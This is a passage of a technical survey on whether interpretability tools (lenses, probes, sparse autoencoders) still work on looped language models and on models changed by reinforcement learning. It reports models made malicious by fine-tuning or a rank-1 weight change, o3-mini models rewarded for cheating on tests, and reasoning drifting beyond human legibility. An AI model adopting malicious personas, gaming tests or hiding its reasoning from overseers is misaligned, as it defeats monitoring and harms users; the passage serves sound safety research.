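Huginn and Ouro were both trained on text as looped models, starting from random weights. Their shared origin therefore can't explain why the tools work at different points in them, but comparing the two can't show whether a different origin would matter. Testing that requires looped models with another origin, which several teams have made by converting ordinary text models.

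### Loops made from ordinary models

McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, converted three text models of about a billion parameters each (Llama 3.2, OLMo-2 and TinyLlama) into models that repeat a block of layers. They kept the first four of TinyLlama's 22 layers as entry layers, layers 11 to 18 as the repeating block and the last four as exit layers, and discarded the rest. The block can take its own output as input because all layers add to the same residual stream, but the model needs further training to benefit from the repetition. A new linear map combines the block's state with the entry layers' output before every pass, and the number of passes varies randomly during training. The converted models have roughly Huginn's design but start from the weights of ordinary text models.

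Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, trained a loop of the same general design from random weights. Another team made LoopUS from Qwen3-1.7B. LoopUS is closer to Ouro because the prompt enters only once.

Origin and design aren't fully independent in practice. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that repeating the layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base alone did not improve the model's predictions. The conversion worked once the researchers added a smoothed exit loss and one learned number that sets how much of the token vectors to mix back in at each pass.

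Olszowiec and colleagues compared eight looped models, six of which appear below. The other two are versions of Ouro fine-tuned for reasoning. A token counts as final at pass 1 if the model's top word never changes after that pass. The figures for answer tokens are averages over four sets of prompts.

| Model | Starting weights | Prompt at every pass | Depth in training | Answer tokens final at pass 1 | Prompt tokens final at pass 1 | Tokens whose state settles |
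| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ouro-1.4B | random | no | 4 passes, loss after each | 80% | 66% | 10–19% |
| Ouro-2.6B | random | no | 4 passes, loss after each | 89% | 65% | 93–96% |
| Huginn | random | yes | random, mean 32 | 33% | 53% | 98–99% |
| Parcae | random | yes | random, mean 8 | 88% | 61% | 100% |
| Rec-OLMo | OLMo-2 | yes | random, mean 16 | 88% | 77% | 100% |
| LoopUS | Qwen3-1.7B | no | learned stopping point, up to 20 | 33% | 39% | 100% |

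### When the top word stops changing

Olszowiec and colleagues let each model write an answer, then decoded the state after every pass with the model's own output layers. In Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, those layers include the exit layers, so the method used on these three models is the coda lens rather than the plain logit lens. Between 76 and 89% of answer tokens were final at the first pass in the four Ouro models, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, compared with 33% in both Huginn and LoopUS. LoopUS reached 96% by the second pass, while Huginn needed 8 to 11 of its 16 passes to reach 90%.

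Origin does not predict these scores. Parcae and Rec-OLMo score the same, although only Rec-OLMo began as an ordinary model. Huginn and LoopUS also differ in origin but score the same as each other. Olszowiec and colleagues attribute the differences between the eight models largely to loop design, above all to whether the prompt enters again at every pass. But prompt re-entry doesn't predict scores on this measure either, since some models score high and others low both with and without it.

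The amount of computation in one pass might explain part of the pattern. Before the first readout, a token goes through 8 layers in Huginn, 14 in Rec-OLMo, 24 in Parcae and 24 or 48 in Ouro, counting entry and exit layers. But LoopUS has 28 and still scores 33%.

Another part of the gap may come from the text the models generate. Parcae and Rec-OLMo are base models without chat training, and their output is often repetitive. On adversarial prompts, 52% of Parcae's answers and 36% of Rec-OLMo's were broken even under normal conditions. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so its tokens will often be final at the first pass. Prompt tokens allow a fairer comparison because they are the same for every model. On those tokens, the gap between Parcae and Huginn shrinks from 55 percentage points to 8.

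Loop design does predict how the models respond to noise. Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the loop's starting state. Noise four times as large as the state made Ouro and LoopUS produce broken or unrelated text, while noise fifty times as large had little effect on Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo. This difference appears in models of both origins, but it follows almost directly from how the test works, because the three models that tolerated the noise always start from a random state and the noise left their copy of the prompt untouched. A harder test would disturb that copy.

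When a researcher uses activation patching to replace an early state in a loop that receives the prompt at every pass, the next pass can recover the lost information from the prompt.

### Which states reach a fixed point

A loop has reached a fixed point when another pass through the block returns the same state. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four models for 128 passes on arithmetic problems and measured how far each earlier state was from the final one. Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama approached a fixed point quickly, but Ouro-1.4B kept drifting.

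Each layer inside the block then has its own fixed point. If the block returns the state x unchanged, the first layer receives x on every pass and gives the same output, so the next layer does too. A frozen tool fitted to one layer after the states converge will therefore keep working on later passes. Before they converge, researchers have to test whether a frozen tool works.

To explain why some loops converge, Blayney and colleagues write the update as

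xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B e + R(xₜ, e)

where e is the encoded prompt, A and B are matrices, and R contains everything nonlinear. Leave out R and suppose that x is a single number, with B e = 1. If A = 0.5, a loop that starts at 0 moves through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 towards 2, and a loop that starts at 10 moves through 6, 4 and 3 towards the same value. If A = 1, the state grows by 1 at every pass and never settles. For matrices, the condition is that A's largest eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1. It was 0.48 in the converted Llama and 0.52 in the converted OLMo-2. Without the prompt at every pass, A is the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all exactly 1.

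This linear picture leaves out most of what a transformer does, and it doesn't strictly apply to Huginn or Ouro, which also normalise the residual stream. Blayney and colleagues therefore tested the designs directly on untrained 12-layer networks. Most kinds of normalisation produced a fixed point when the network received the prompt at every pass, but none did when it didn't. With Ouro's kind of normalisation, the state remained unstable even with the prompt at every pass. Because the networks were untrained, these differences came entirely from architecture.

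In another experiment, they trained small versions of Parcae that differed only in A, which they replaced with a single number between 0.25 and 1. With A at 1, the state kept growing, and predictions got worse when the model ran for more passes than in training. With A at 0.25, predictions and attention patterns stayed stable.

Blayney and colleagues' result on Ouro doesn't necessarily conflict with the table, where the states of Ouro-2.6B settle for at least 93% of tokens. They tested the 1.4-billion-parameter version, which rarely settles in Olszowiec and colleagues' study either. The studies also measure different things. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six passes and counted a token as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as long as its first ones, but steps can shrink without the state ever reaching a fixed point.

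The two sizes of Ouro share an origin, a tokenizer and a loop design, yet one settles about five times as often as the other. Fine-tuning for reasoning raised the smaller model's settling rate from 10–19% to 40–62%. Neither origin nor the basic loop design can explain these differences.

Blayney and colleagues also compared how widely attention spreads over earlier tokens at each layer of a pass. The converted Llama's profile stayed close to the original Llama's, with a correlation of 0.89. This similarity may not be due to its origin, because Parcae, which inherited no weights, matched a one-pass version of itself almost as well, at 0.81. Huginn's correlation with Llama was −0.24. The team suggests that Huginn's repeated normalisation prevents massive activations, which produce the usual profile. Consistent with this, the converted Llama lost its profile when they switched off the part of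 the network that creates its massive activations. However, Llama is a less suitable comparison for Huginn than the one-pass model is for Parcae, because Llama and Huginn also differ in size and training data.

The tools may not need a separate description of each attention head for each pass. Olszowiec and colleagues found that in all eight models, each head in the block's last layer attended to similar places throughout the loop. On their scale, a score of 1 means that a head's attention changes as much between passes as attention differs between two heads. The models scored between 0.02 and 0.44. These scores don't measure what information a head copies.

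### What training requires of the early passes

Training with a random number of passes puts less pressure on the early passes than Ouro's approach of applying a loss after every pass, though the size of the difference depends on the training details.

Prairie and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter looped model in two ways, choosing either one random depth for a whole group of sequences or a separate depth for each sequence. The loss after eight passes was almost the same, at 2.97 with shared depths and 2.98 with separate depths. After one pass, separate depths lowered the loss from 8.99 to 3.38, equivalent to choosing between about 29 equally likely tokens instead of about 8,000. The two models had the same kind of origin and the same architecture, but only the one trained with separate depths gave a useful readout after the first pass.

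This is the most direct evidence that training can determine whether an early state decodes to sensible words. It might also help explain Huginn's results, since Huginn rarely had to produce an answer after one pass in training. McLeish and colleagues recommend starting training with few passes and slowly raising the average number, which would give a converted model more practice at stopping early.

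Training with a target for each pass can also shape what the loop computes. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (Shapiro, 2026) converted Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct into a looped model and trained it to produce the correct intermediate step on each pass. The model learned to compute one step of the task per pass, and continued to do so when Shapiro later graded only the final answers. Training just 6 million added parameters, with the original weights frozen, worked about as well as training the whole block (83.8% against 84.0% accuracy). A model whose weights come almost entirely from training on ordinary text can thus learn an orderly sequence of hidden steps, which Lu and colleagues did not find in Huginn.

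Some structure appears without a loss on the intermediate passes. Blayney and colleagues trained small looped models from random weights with exactly four passes and a loss only after the last one. Each pass still developed an attention profile similar to that of an ordinary transformer. They did not report whether a logit lens could decode the earlier passes. Testing this would show whether Ouro's loss after every pass is necessary for readable states or just helpful.

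### Moving probes between passes and checkpoints

Kirin used linear probes, which don't depend on the unembedding, mainly on Ouro-RLTT, a version of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking with additional reinforcement learning. The probe compares two finished answers to the same question, A and B:

s(A, B) = w·(h_A − h_B)

A positive score means the probe ranks A higher. Kirin fitted w on groups of answers about mathematics, coding, logic, reasoning and alignment, and measured how often the answer the probe scored highest was among the best in its group. At layer 8, accuracy was 0.40 on the first pass, 0.56 on the second and 0.63 on the third, compared with 0.28 by chance.

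Kirin then moved probes between passes without refitting them. The changes below are relative to a probe fitted on the pass where the test took place:

| Layer | Accuracy of a probe fitted and tested on pass 1 | Fitted on pass 1, tested on pass 4 | Fitted on pass 4, tested on pass 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.40 | −0.211 | −0.045 |
| 16 | 0.43 | −0.131 | −0.021 |
| 24 | 0.42 | −0.108 | +0.009 |

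An earlier version of the paper tested probes only by moving them to later passes, and concluded that the first pass stores the information in different coordinates. Kirin withdrew this conclusion after moving probes to earlier passes. If the coordinates were different, a probe fitted on pass 4 should fail on pass 1, but it did nearly as well as one fitted on pass 1. The signal on pass 1 is probably weak, so a probe fitted there gets only a rough estimate of the right direction. A frozen probe can therefore fail because it was poorly estimated, even if the coordinates haven't changed.

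The evidence for a shared direction is weaker than the last column suggests, because the probes on pass 1 have low accuracy, which is easy to match. Probes that Kirin fitted to shuffled labels still scored between 0.33 and 0.42, and Kirin could not explain why. At layer 8, the real probe beat the shuffled one by only 0.06 on pass 1, compared with 0.19 on pass 4. There was no shuffled probe for pass 1 at the other two layers. The evidence is stronger for passes 2 to 4, where accuracy is much higher and moving a probe in either direction did not measurably reduce it.

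Frozen probes also worked across training stages. On the base and Thinking versions of Ouro-2.6B, probes fitted on Ouro-RLTT came within 0.028 of probes fitted on those versions themselves. All three models share their starting weights, so this is consistent with the earlier results on chat and distilled models.

Many of the wrong answers were made by corrupting correct ones, and these errors may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. In a test on 16 questions, the ranking probes were no better than chance at recognising which of the model's own answers were correct (AUROC 0.35 to 0.48). A developer couldn't rely on such a probe as a monitor just because it transfers well.

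Looping isn't necessary for this kind of probe either. On a larger set of answers, a probe fitted on MiniCPM-2B, an ordinary transformer, scored 0.544, compared with 0.627 for Ouro-RLTT. Kirin does not attribute the difference to looping, because the two models also differ in width, data and objective. In Huginn, accuracy rose from 0.33 on the first pass to 0.44 on the eighth, and a probe fitted on the first pass lost 0.093 when applied to the eighth, much as in Ouro.

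### Changing only the origin

The evidence that architecture and training matter is stronger than the evidence that origin does, partly because researchers have tested architecture and training separately. Removing the prompt from later passes prevents untrained networks from reaching a fixed point, and changing how depth is sampled during training makes the first pass readable. No one has published an equally clean test of how origin affects a readout.

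The comparison of eight models can't fill this gap. Rec-OLMo and Huginn have similar loops, but they differ in width, training data and tokenizer as well as in the origin of their weights. The tokenizer alone could affect the share of tokens that are final at the first pass. If it splits words into more pieces, more of the tokens are word endings, which are easy to guess. Olszowiec and colleagues warn that such differences prevent earlier studies from identifying which ones matter. Applying the same measurements to all eight models doesn't remove these differences.

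McLeish and colleagues have trained a pair of models that would be much better suited to the question. Both have two entry layers, four repeating layers and two exit layers, and both were trained on the same text, about 120 billion tokens. One started with Llama's weights and the other with random ones. The Llama-based model reached a lower loss. After 1,000 steps, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, improved with more passes through the repeating layers, while the randomly initialized model was still near chance at every depth. The team compared only the models' loss and accuracy, so lenses and probes remain to be tried on them.

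Such a test would have to account for the difference in skill, because the weaker model may compute fewer intermediate results. McLeish and colleagues estimate that the model with random starting weights would need at least 950 billion tokens to reach the same loss. It would take less compute to compare checkpoints with equal loss and use only questions that both models answer correctly.

*Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides a good template for studying the effect of design. Huang and colleagues trained looped models from random weights on the same text, with about the same number of parameters and the same total depth of 112 layers. Some models repeated the whole stack, as Ouro does, and others repeated only a middle block, as Huginn does. Each kind was trained both with and without the prompt supplied again at every pass. Repeating only the middle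 block raised the score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 20.8% to 32.8%. Supplying the prompt again then lowered it to 29.2%, but improved results on tasks that depend more on the prompt. The paper reports benchmark scores for these models, but no lens or probe results.

Researchers could separate the effects of origin, loop design and supervision by adding a version of each model that starts from pretrained weights, and training every version both with and without a loss after each pass. They could then run the same checks as in the experiment proposed earlier for continuous thoughts, with the coda lens added. If origin matters independently, the pretrained versions should differ from the others in the same way under every design.

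## Does reinforcement learning move a text model out of the tools' reach?

Reasoning models differ from chat models mainly in a long round of reinforcement learning, so comparing the two helps show how much the training objective matters when little else changes. Early results suggest that the tools still work after this training. Frozen probes scored almost the same on the few reward-trained checkpoints Tsatsos tried, and Kirin's probes worked on versions of Ouro with and without reward training.

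### Learning from graded attempts

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and a program grades the final answers. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each solution the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight solutions are right, each of those scores +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Training then makes every token of the two right solutions more likely and every token of the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

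In reinforcement learning, the model learns from text it wrote itself, and most of those tokens were already likely. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions, by contrast, also trains it to predict wording it would never have chosen. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the benefit of reinforcement learning as a reranking of tokens the base model already favours, at a few points where it is uncertain. A method that trained only at those points did as well on mathematics with much less compute. If that is all reinforcement learning does, there is little reason to expect it to disturb the hidden states.

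When reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, the model may write any reasoning that leads to the right answer, whereas supervised training ties the reasoning to a fixed text. Some developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model's word probabilities, and others leave it out.

### One dictionary for two models

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared the two kinds of training on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one version of Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and another to imitate correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model, and did the same with Qwen2.5-7B. They then fitted crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that share one set of features between two models:

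f = ReLU(W_base h_base + W_tuned h_tuned + b)

ĥ_base = D_base f + b_base

ĥ_tuned = D_tuned f + b_tuned

Both models read the same text, and each feature has a single activation but two directions, one for rebuilding each model's hidden state. If a feature matters only in the tuned model, its direction for the base model should shrink towards zero. The normalized relative norm measures this for feature k:

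NRN = ‖d_tuned‖₁ / (‖d_base‖₁ + ‖d_tuned‖₁)

Here d_base and d_tuned are the feature's directions in the base and tuned models, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A value of 0.5 means the models share the feature equally, 1 means only the tuned model has it, and 0 means only the base model does. Norms of 3 in the tuned model and 1 in the base model would give 0.75.

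Most features were close to 0.5 after either kind of training. After supervised fine-tuning, though, a substantial number were above 0.8, with some close to 1. Others were close to 0, which suggests that the model had dropped those features. After reinforcement learning, very few features were close to 0 or 1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern, and so did a crosscoder that Shi and colleagues fitted on the base model and both tuned versions at once.

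The comparison varies more than the training objective. The supervised runs used a learning rate 50 times higher and trained on text from a stronger model. Supervised fine-tuning also cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on CommonsenseQA from 77.6% to 30.1%, while reinforcement learning cut it only to 76.1%. A gentler supervised run might have produced much shorter tails. A fairer comparison would match how far the weights moved, or would fine-tune the base model on the reward-trained model's solutions.

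A value of 0.5 also doesn't mean that a frozen tool will work. The norm compares the lengths of the two directions and ignores the angle between them. If training had rotated every hidden state, the crosscoder could learn the rotated directions in D_tuned and most features would still score about 0.5. Because the crosscoder is refitted, it provides evidence that the two models have the same features, but not that they store them in the same coordinates.

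Shi and colleagues also looked for the features behind the reward-trained models' better results outside mathematics, and found 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. When the researchers set these features to zero, the reward-trained models failed on 14 to 46% of the questions that they had answered correctly and the base models had not. Amplifying the same features in the base models led them to answer 12.5 to 56% of those questions correctly.

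Part of the second result could be luck. The base model had got all of these questions wrong, and most were multiple choice. On a question with four options, any disturbance that makes the model switch to another option at random will give the right answer a third of the time. The smaller model's gains on two such tests were 36.3% and 33.3%. A comparison with randomly chosen features would settle this, but the paper doesn't report one.

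### One direction per weight matrix

The weights themselves also suggest that reinforcement learning makes a limited change. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted each base model's weights from those of its reward-trained version and split every difference matrix into components:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

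Each component is a rank-1 matrix, which responds to one direction v in its input and adds a multiple of one direction u to its output. The team kept only the largest component of each difference matrix, scaled it up to the size of the whole difference, and added it to the base model. On average, this gave 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy on reasoning tests. The procedure did not work for models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation.

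The 99% is a ratio of accuracies, so the share of the improvement recovered is a little lower. If the base model scored 40% and the trained one 50%, a ratio of 99% would mean a score of 49.5%, or 95% of the gain. The first component makes up a larger share of the update than in supervised fine-tuning, but it reproduced the gains only after the team had scaled it up, so the result doesn't show that it makes up nearly all of the update.

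A low-rank update gives some reason to expect a frozen tool to keep working. A rank-1 change could not produce the rotation that Ashkboos and colleagues used, which changes the weights in almost every direction at once. However, small changes to a model's hundreds of weight matrices can add up from layer to layer, and the trained model also contains the rest of the update, beyond the rank-1 part. The size of the update may matter more than its rank. Cai and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and distillation changed the weights 10 to 100 times as much as reinforcement learning did, and visibly moved the input vectors for words, which reinforcement learning left almost in place.

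A small change can still be harmful. Researchers at OpenAI cite work in which Turner and others made models broadly malicious with a rank-1 change to a single weight matrix.

### A frozen SAE before and after training

In *SAEPO*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a frozen SAE still fitted a model after reinforcement learning. They fitted the SAE on Qwen3-1.7B-Base using educational web pages, then trained the model for 250 steps on mathematics or programming with GRPO or a similar algorithm. They ran the original and trained models on the same solutions and took the cosine between each hidden state and its SAE reconstruction. They also checked how many of the base model's 1,000 most frequent features stayed in the top 1,000 after training.

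| Task | Cosine before | Cosine after | Frequent features kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.957 | 0.932 to 0.940 | 94.3 to 94.8% |
| Programming | 0.952 | 0.945 to 0.949 | 96.6 to 97.1% |

The small drop in the cosines understates the loss. Squaring them shows that, for mathematics, the share of a state's squared length that the reconstruction misses rises by roughly half, from about 8% to between 12 and 13%. For programming, the share hardly changes.

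The count of frequent features would also miss the feature drift that Galichin and colleagues found in chat models, because a feature can start activating on different tokens while activating just as often.

This training run was also unusually favourable to the SAE. Zhao and colleagues used the SAE to assign credit to individual tokens for a right answer. A token got more credit if its features resembled those in other correct solutions to the same problem, which may have encouraged the model to keep using features the SAE could detect. The run also included a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The paper gives no such measurements for a model trained with plain GRPO.

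The SAE remained useful throughout training. Over three random seeds, the method averaged 39.3% across six mathematics tests, compared with 36.0% for plain GRPO. But the method could work even if features changed meaning during training, because it only requires similar tokens to have similar features at the same point in training.

### Following one dictionary through training

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, wanted to know whether reinforcement learning creates new features. An SAE fitted only on the base model is badly suited to this, because it has no direction for a feature that appears later. They therefore pooled hidden states from the base model and all of its reward-trained checkpoints and fitted one SAE on the mixture. A new feature could then get a direction of its own, which would be inactive in the base model and become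 active during training. For each feature f, they measured

Δ_f = average activation at the end − average activation at the start

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps and used 13 checkpoints. Only about ten features changed much, and the changes were gradual and largest in the late layers. The features that strengthened were active on arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of reasoning steps. Those that weakened were active on the objects and units in a problem and on connecting phrases. Three other training set-ups, including two different algorithms, shifted the features in broadly similar ways, with an average rank correlation of 0.42.

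The paper does not report the number of new features. It also describes an artificial test in which the researchers would know the correct features in advance, but reports no results from it. So the question that motivated the method remains open.

What training strengthened was mostly a way of presenting answers. The reward required the model to put its answer inside special tags or a box, and the base model rarely did so. Du and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened features to the base model's hidden states, with no further training:

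| Model | Right answer in any format | Right answer in the required format | Any answer in the required format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 27.5% | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Base with the directions added | 33.3% | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 30.8% | 17.5% | 53.3% |

The intervention reproduced the effect of training, but that effect was almost entirely on format. The differences in the first column are well within the margin of error.

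Other experiments suggest that training brought out abilities the base model already had. Du and colleagues took 29 school arithmetic problems that a related model solved only after reinforcement learning. Its base version solved all 29 at least once when given 64 attempts at each. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the base model's accuracy on the same kind of problem from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost as high as the 76.0% it reached through reinforcement learning. The examples also shifted the features in a way similar to reinforcement learning (ρ = 0.46).

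Removing a set of features active during arithmetic lowered the reward-trained model's accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features had almost no effect. But artificially activating the arithmetic features in the base model recovered only 6 points of a roughly 34-point gain. These features stay active while the reward-trained model writes a solution, but fade in the base model. A tool that only checks whether a feature exists would miss this difference.

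The SAE limits how much these results can rule out. It left 52% of the variance unexplained at the start of training and 54% at the end, so a new feature could easily lie in the part it doesn't capture. Du and colleagues also fitted it only on the last token of each prompt, just before the model starts to write. Features for formatting an answer are likely to be prominent there, but features that arise only in the middle of a long solution would be missing. And since the SAE's training data included activations from the trained checkpoints, the steady fit doesn't show that an SAE fitted on the base model would have worked equally well.

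### Persona features in GPT-4o

The largest model in these studies is GPT-4o. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated why a model that learns to give bad advice on one subject, such as car repair, can become malicious on unrelated ones. They fitted an SAE with 2.1 million features to the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using text from its pretraining data. They then applied the SAE unchanged to the chat version, before and after fine-tuning that version on bad advice.

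The team ranked the features by how much more active they became on 44 test questions, then added the directions of the top 1,000 to the original chat model one at a time. Ten of them strongly affected how malicious its answers were. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original model malicious, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less malicious. The rise in its activity perfectly separated the malicious models from the harmless ones.

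The frozen SAE even detected a change in models that still gave no malicious answers in the tests. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad.

It would be easy to cite this as evidence that a base model's SAE survives reinforcement learning, because the paper contains reinforcement learning experiments too. But those used a different model:

| Model | Training in the experiment | SAE results |
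| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, on bad advice or insecure code | supervised | yes |
| GPT-4o, on examples of cheating at programming tests | supervised | yes |
| GPT-4o without safety training | reward model, then supervised | yes |
| o3-mini, rewarded for bad advice | reinforcement learning | none |
| o3-mini family, rewarded for passing tests it could cheat on | reinforcement learning | none |

The o3-mini models rewarded for bad advice also became malicious, and some described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona. This suggests that reinforcement learning can draw on the same personas, but the evidence comes from the models' text, not their hidden states.

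The third row involves reinforcement in a weaker sense. OpenAI trained this version to answer every request, using a reward model, which is a second network that scores answers. GPT-4o's ordinary post-training apparently also included some reinforcement learning. The model had therefore had some training on reward before the experiments began, and the SAE still worked on it, but it had not had the long training on checkable problems that produces a reasoning model. Wang and colleagues warn that they studied only brief fine-tuning, and that longer training may require other tools, such as crosscoders.

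### Tasks the base model can't do

The controlled reinforcement learning runs above are all short. Zhao and colleagues' measurements cover 250 steps, and Shi and colleagues' single pass through 47,000 problems comes to about 370 batches. Du and colleagues continued one run for another 2,000 steps. This improved the reasoning itself, raising the share of correct answers, regardless of format, from 30.0% to 40.8%. But they report only accuracy for that run, so it doesn't show whether the dictionary still fitted.

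The choice of task may matter more than the number of training steps. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, found that when the base model could not already produce the required behaviour, reinforcement learning moved the written reasoning further from ordinary language than supervised fine-tuning did. The runs in which the tools worked well used school and competition mathematics or programming, and in Du and colleagues' test the base model could already solve every problem that training seemed to have taught it to solve. One would expect the least change under those conditions.

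The drift is already visible in large models. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of GPT-5's reasoning that includes the line "Ear illusions." DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning, mixed English and Chinese, and a penalty for mixing languages made its text more readable but its answers worse. Sullivan and Koller also cite a study in which deleting the illegible passages considerably lowered reasoning models' performance, so at least some of this text seems to be useful to the model. Short runs can have the opposite effect. Training weakened features for garbled characters and stray East Asian text in one of Du and colleagues' models.

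Sullivan and Koller also offer a proof that drift is unavoidable. They define it as the average of

KL(human text ‖ model's text)

over prompts, where each text includes both the reasoning and the answer. They prove that supervised fine-tuning keeps this quantity below a fixed limit, that reinforcement learning does not, and that any limit on it also limits the reward a model can reach.

The last result is weaker than it sounds, because a model can drift in this sense while still reasoning in plain English. Suppose that people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. To get the highest reward, a model must give the right answer every time, so its probability of giving the wrong answer falls towards zero. The KL divergence then grows without limit, because people still give the wrong answer 10% of the time.

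Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the change can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model wrote typical human reasoning on problems people usually get wrong and still got the right answer, its words would have changed meaning. But a model could also write a correct argument that few people would have thought of, in words that anyone can understand.

They did not test interpretability tools on the models that had drifted. There is some reason to expect that the logit lens would still return words, since a reasoning model has to produce its next token through the unembedding even when the text is odd. But it would be harder to tell what those words mean. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, a small Llama model trained by reinforcement learning confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. If the lens showed "dog" at the right moment, it would decode the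 model's state correctly but still mislead the person reading it.

Labeling an SAE's features has the same problem, because the labeler has to understand the text that activates each feature. This problem affects a probe less when its labels come from results, such as whether the final answer was right, than when they depend on what a sentence means.

Sullivan and Koller also found that separate runs drift in different ways, even when they start from the same model and use the same problems. If someone works out what an odd phrase or a relabelled feature means in one reasoning model, that meaning may not hold in another model trained from the same weights.

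## Can the tools read states learned from reward without written reasoning?

The conjecture about alien representations is mainly about models that are rewarded only for their answers and that reason in vectors. Most reasoning models trained on reward still write in words, which gives the tools something to decode. Language models that learn continuous thoughts from reward come closer to the conjecture's case, as do game-playing networks that have never seen text.

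### Why it is hard to reward a vector

Reinforcement learning makes successful choices more likely, so it needs choices that have probabilities. Written tokens have them, but Coconut thoughts don't, because the network computes the same vector every time it gets the same question. This leaves no alternative attempts whose rewards can be compared.

Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, solved this by adding random noise. Their method starts from the same weighted average of word vectors as Soft Thinking, e, and feeds back a noisy version of it:

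ẽ = e + σn

Here n is fresh random noise, and σ sets its size. Because the noise follows a normal distribution, every thought now has a probability density:

log π(ẽ) = −‖ẽ − e‖² / (2σ²) + constant

Training moves e towards an attempt's ẽ if the attempt earns more reward than the others at the same problem, and away from it if the attempt earns less. For example, if one entry of e is 1.0 and the noise raises it to 1.2 in a successful attempt, the model learns to produce a value slightly above 1.0. The method needs only a check of the final answer, not worked solutions. Butt and colleagues used it on Llama and Qwen chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and allowed up to 512 thoughts per problem.

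Thoughts of this kind can't be far from the vocabulary. Each one starts as an average of existing word vectors, with weights that come from the unembedding, and the model can't store anything in the noise because it doesn't control the noise. A logit lens on the last hidden state would only return the word scores the model already used to build the thought. These models are therefore a poor test of the conjecture.

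The trained models also did best when they wrote ordinary words at test time. In one case, training with vectors preserved a model's math performance better than training with words. An eight-billion-parameter Llama scored 44.4% on MATH-500 before reward training on school arithmetic. It scored 44.7% after training with noisy mixtures and 20.2% after training with written tokens. However, these scores don't show how far the hidden states moved.

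*Latent-GRPO* (2026) also builds continuous thoughts from word vectors, and reports that reward alone does not reliably teach a text model to reason in vectors. Its models first learn continuous thoughts from worked solutions, and reward then raises their accuracy on GSM8K-Aug from 47.6% to 66.3%. The finding about reward alone seems to conflict with Butt and colleagues' result, since they started from ordinary chat models. But those chat models performed best when they reasoned in words, so they may never have come to depend on the vectors.

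### Rewarding hidden states

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reward to further train existing Coconut and CODI models, whose thoughts don't pass through the vocabulary. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, made the models' attempts vary. The method estimated how likely a thought was by running the step four times with dropout and measuring how far the thought lay from the average result. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by at most 1.5 percentage points, while the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right rose by 2 to 4 points.

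In every combination of model and test set, consecutive thoughts became less similar to each other, and each sequence of thoughts spanned fewer directions. A shift like this could break a frozen tuned lens or SAE, but it doesn't show whether the new thoughts are harder to decode with a refitted one.

Zheng and Lee (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, used reward to improve what they call latent planning. A problem often has several correct solutions, and they argue that a model trained to compress one of them may learn thoughts that suit only that one. In the first stage of their method, a one-billion-parameter Llama learns continuous thoughts from worked solutions, while a second language model learns to turn the thoughts back into the equations they replaced. In the second stage, the Llama model learns from reward:

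reward = (1 + 0.1 C) × correct + 0.5 × format

The terms "correct" and "format" are each 1 or 0. C is the share of decoded equations whose result reappears in a later equation or in the answer. In the earlier team problem, thoughts that decode to 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24 would have a C of 1. If the second thought decoded to 7 × 2 = 14 instead, the 14 would not reappear, and C would fall to two thirds.

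Training with reward raised the average accuracy on four arithmetic tests from 45.8% to 47.7%, and Zheng and Lee give examples in which the decoded steps became more consistent. Their work is the most direct attempt so far to turn reward-trained thoughts into text. However, the reward is higher for thoughts that the decoder turns into tidy equations, whether or not the model uses those equations.

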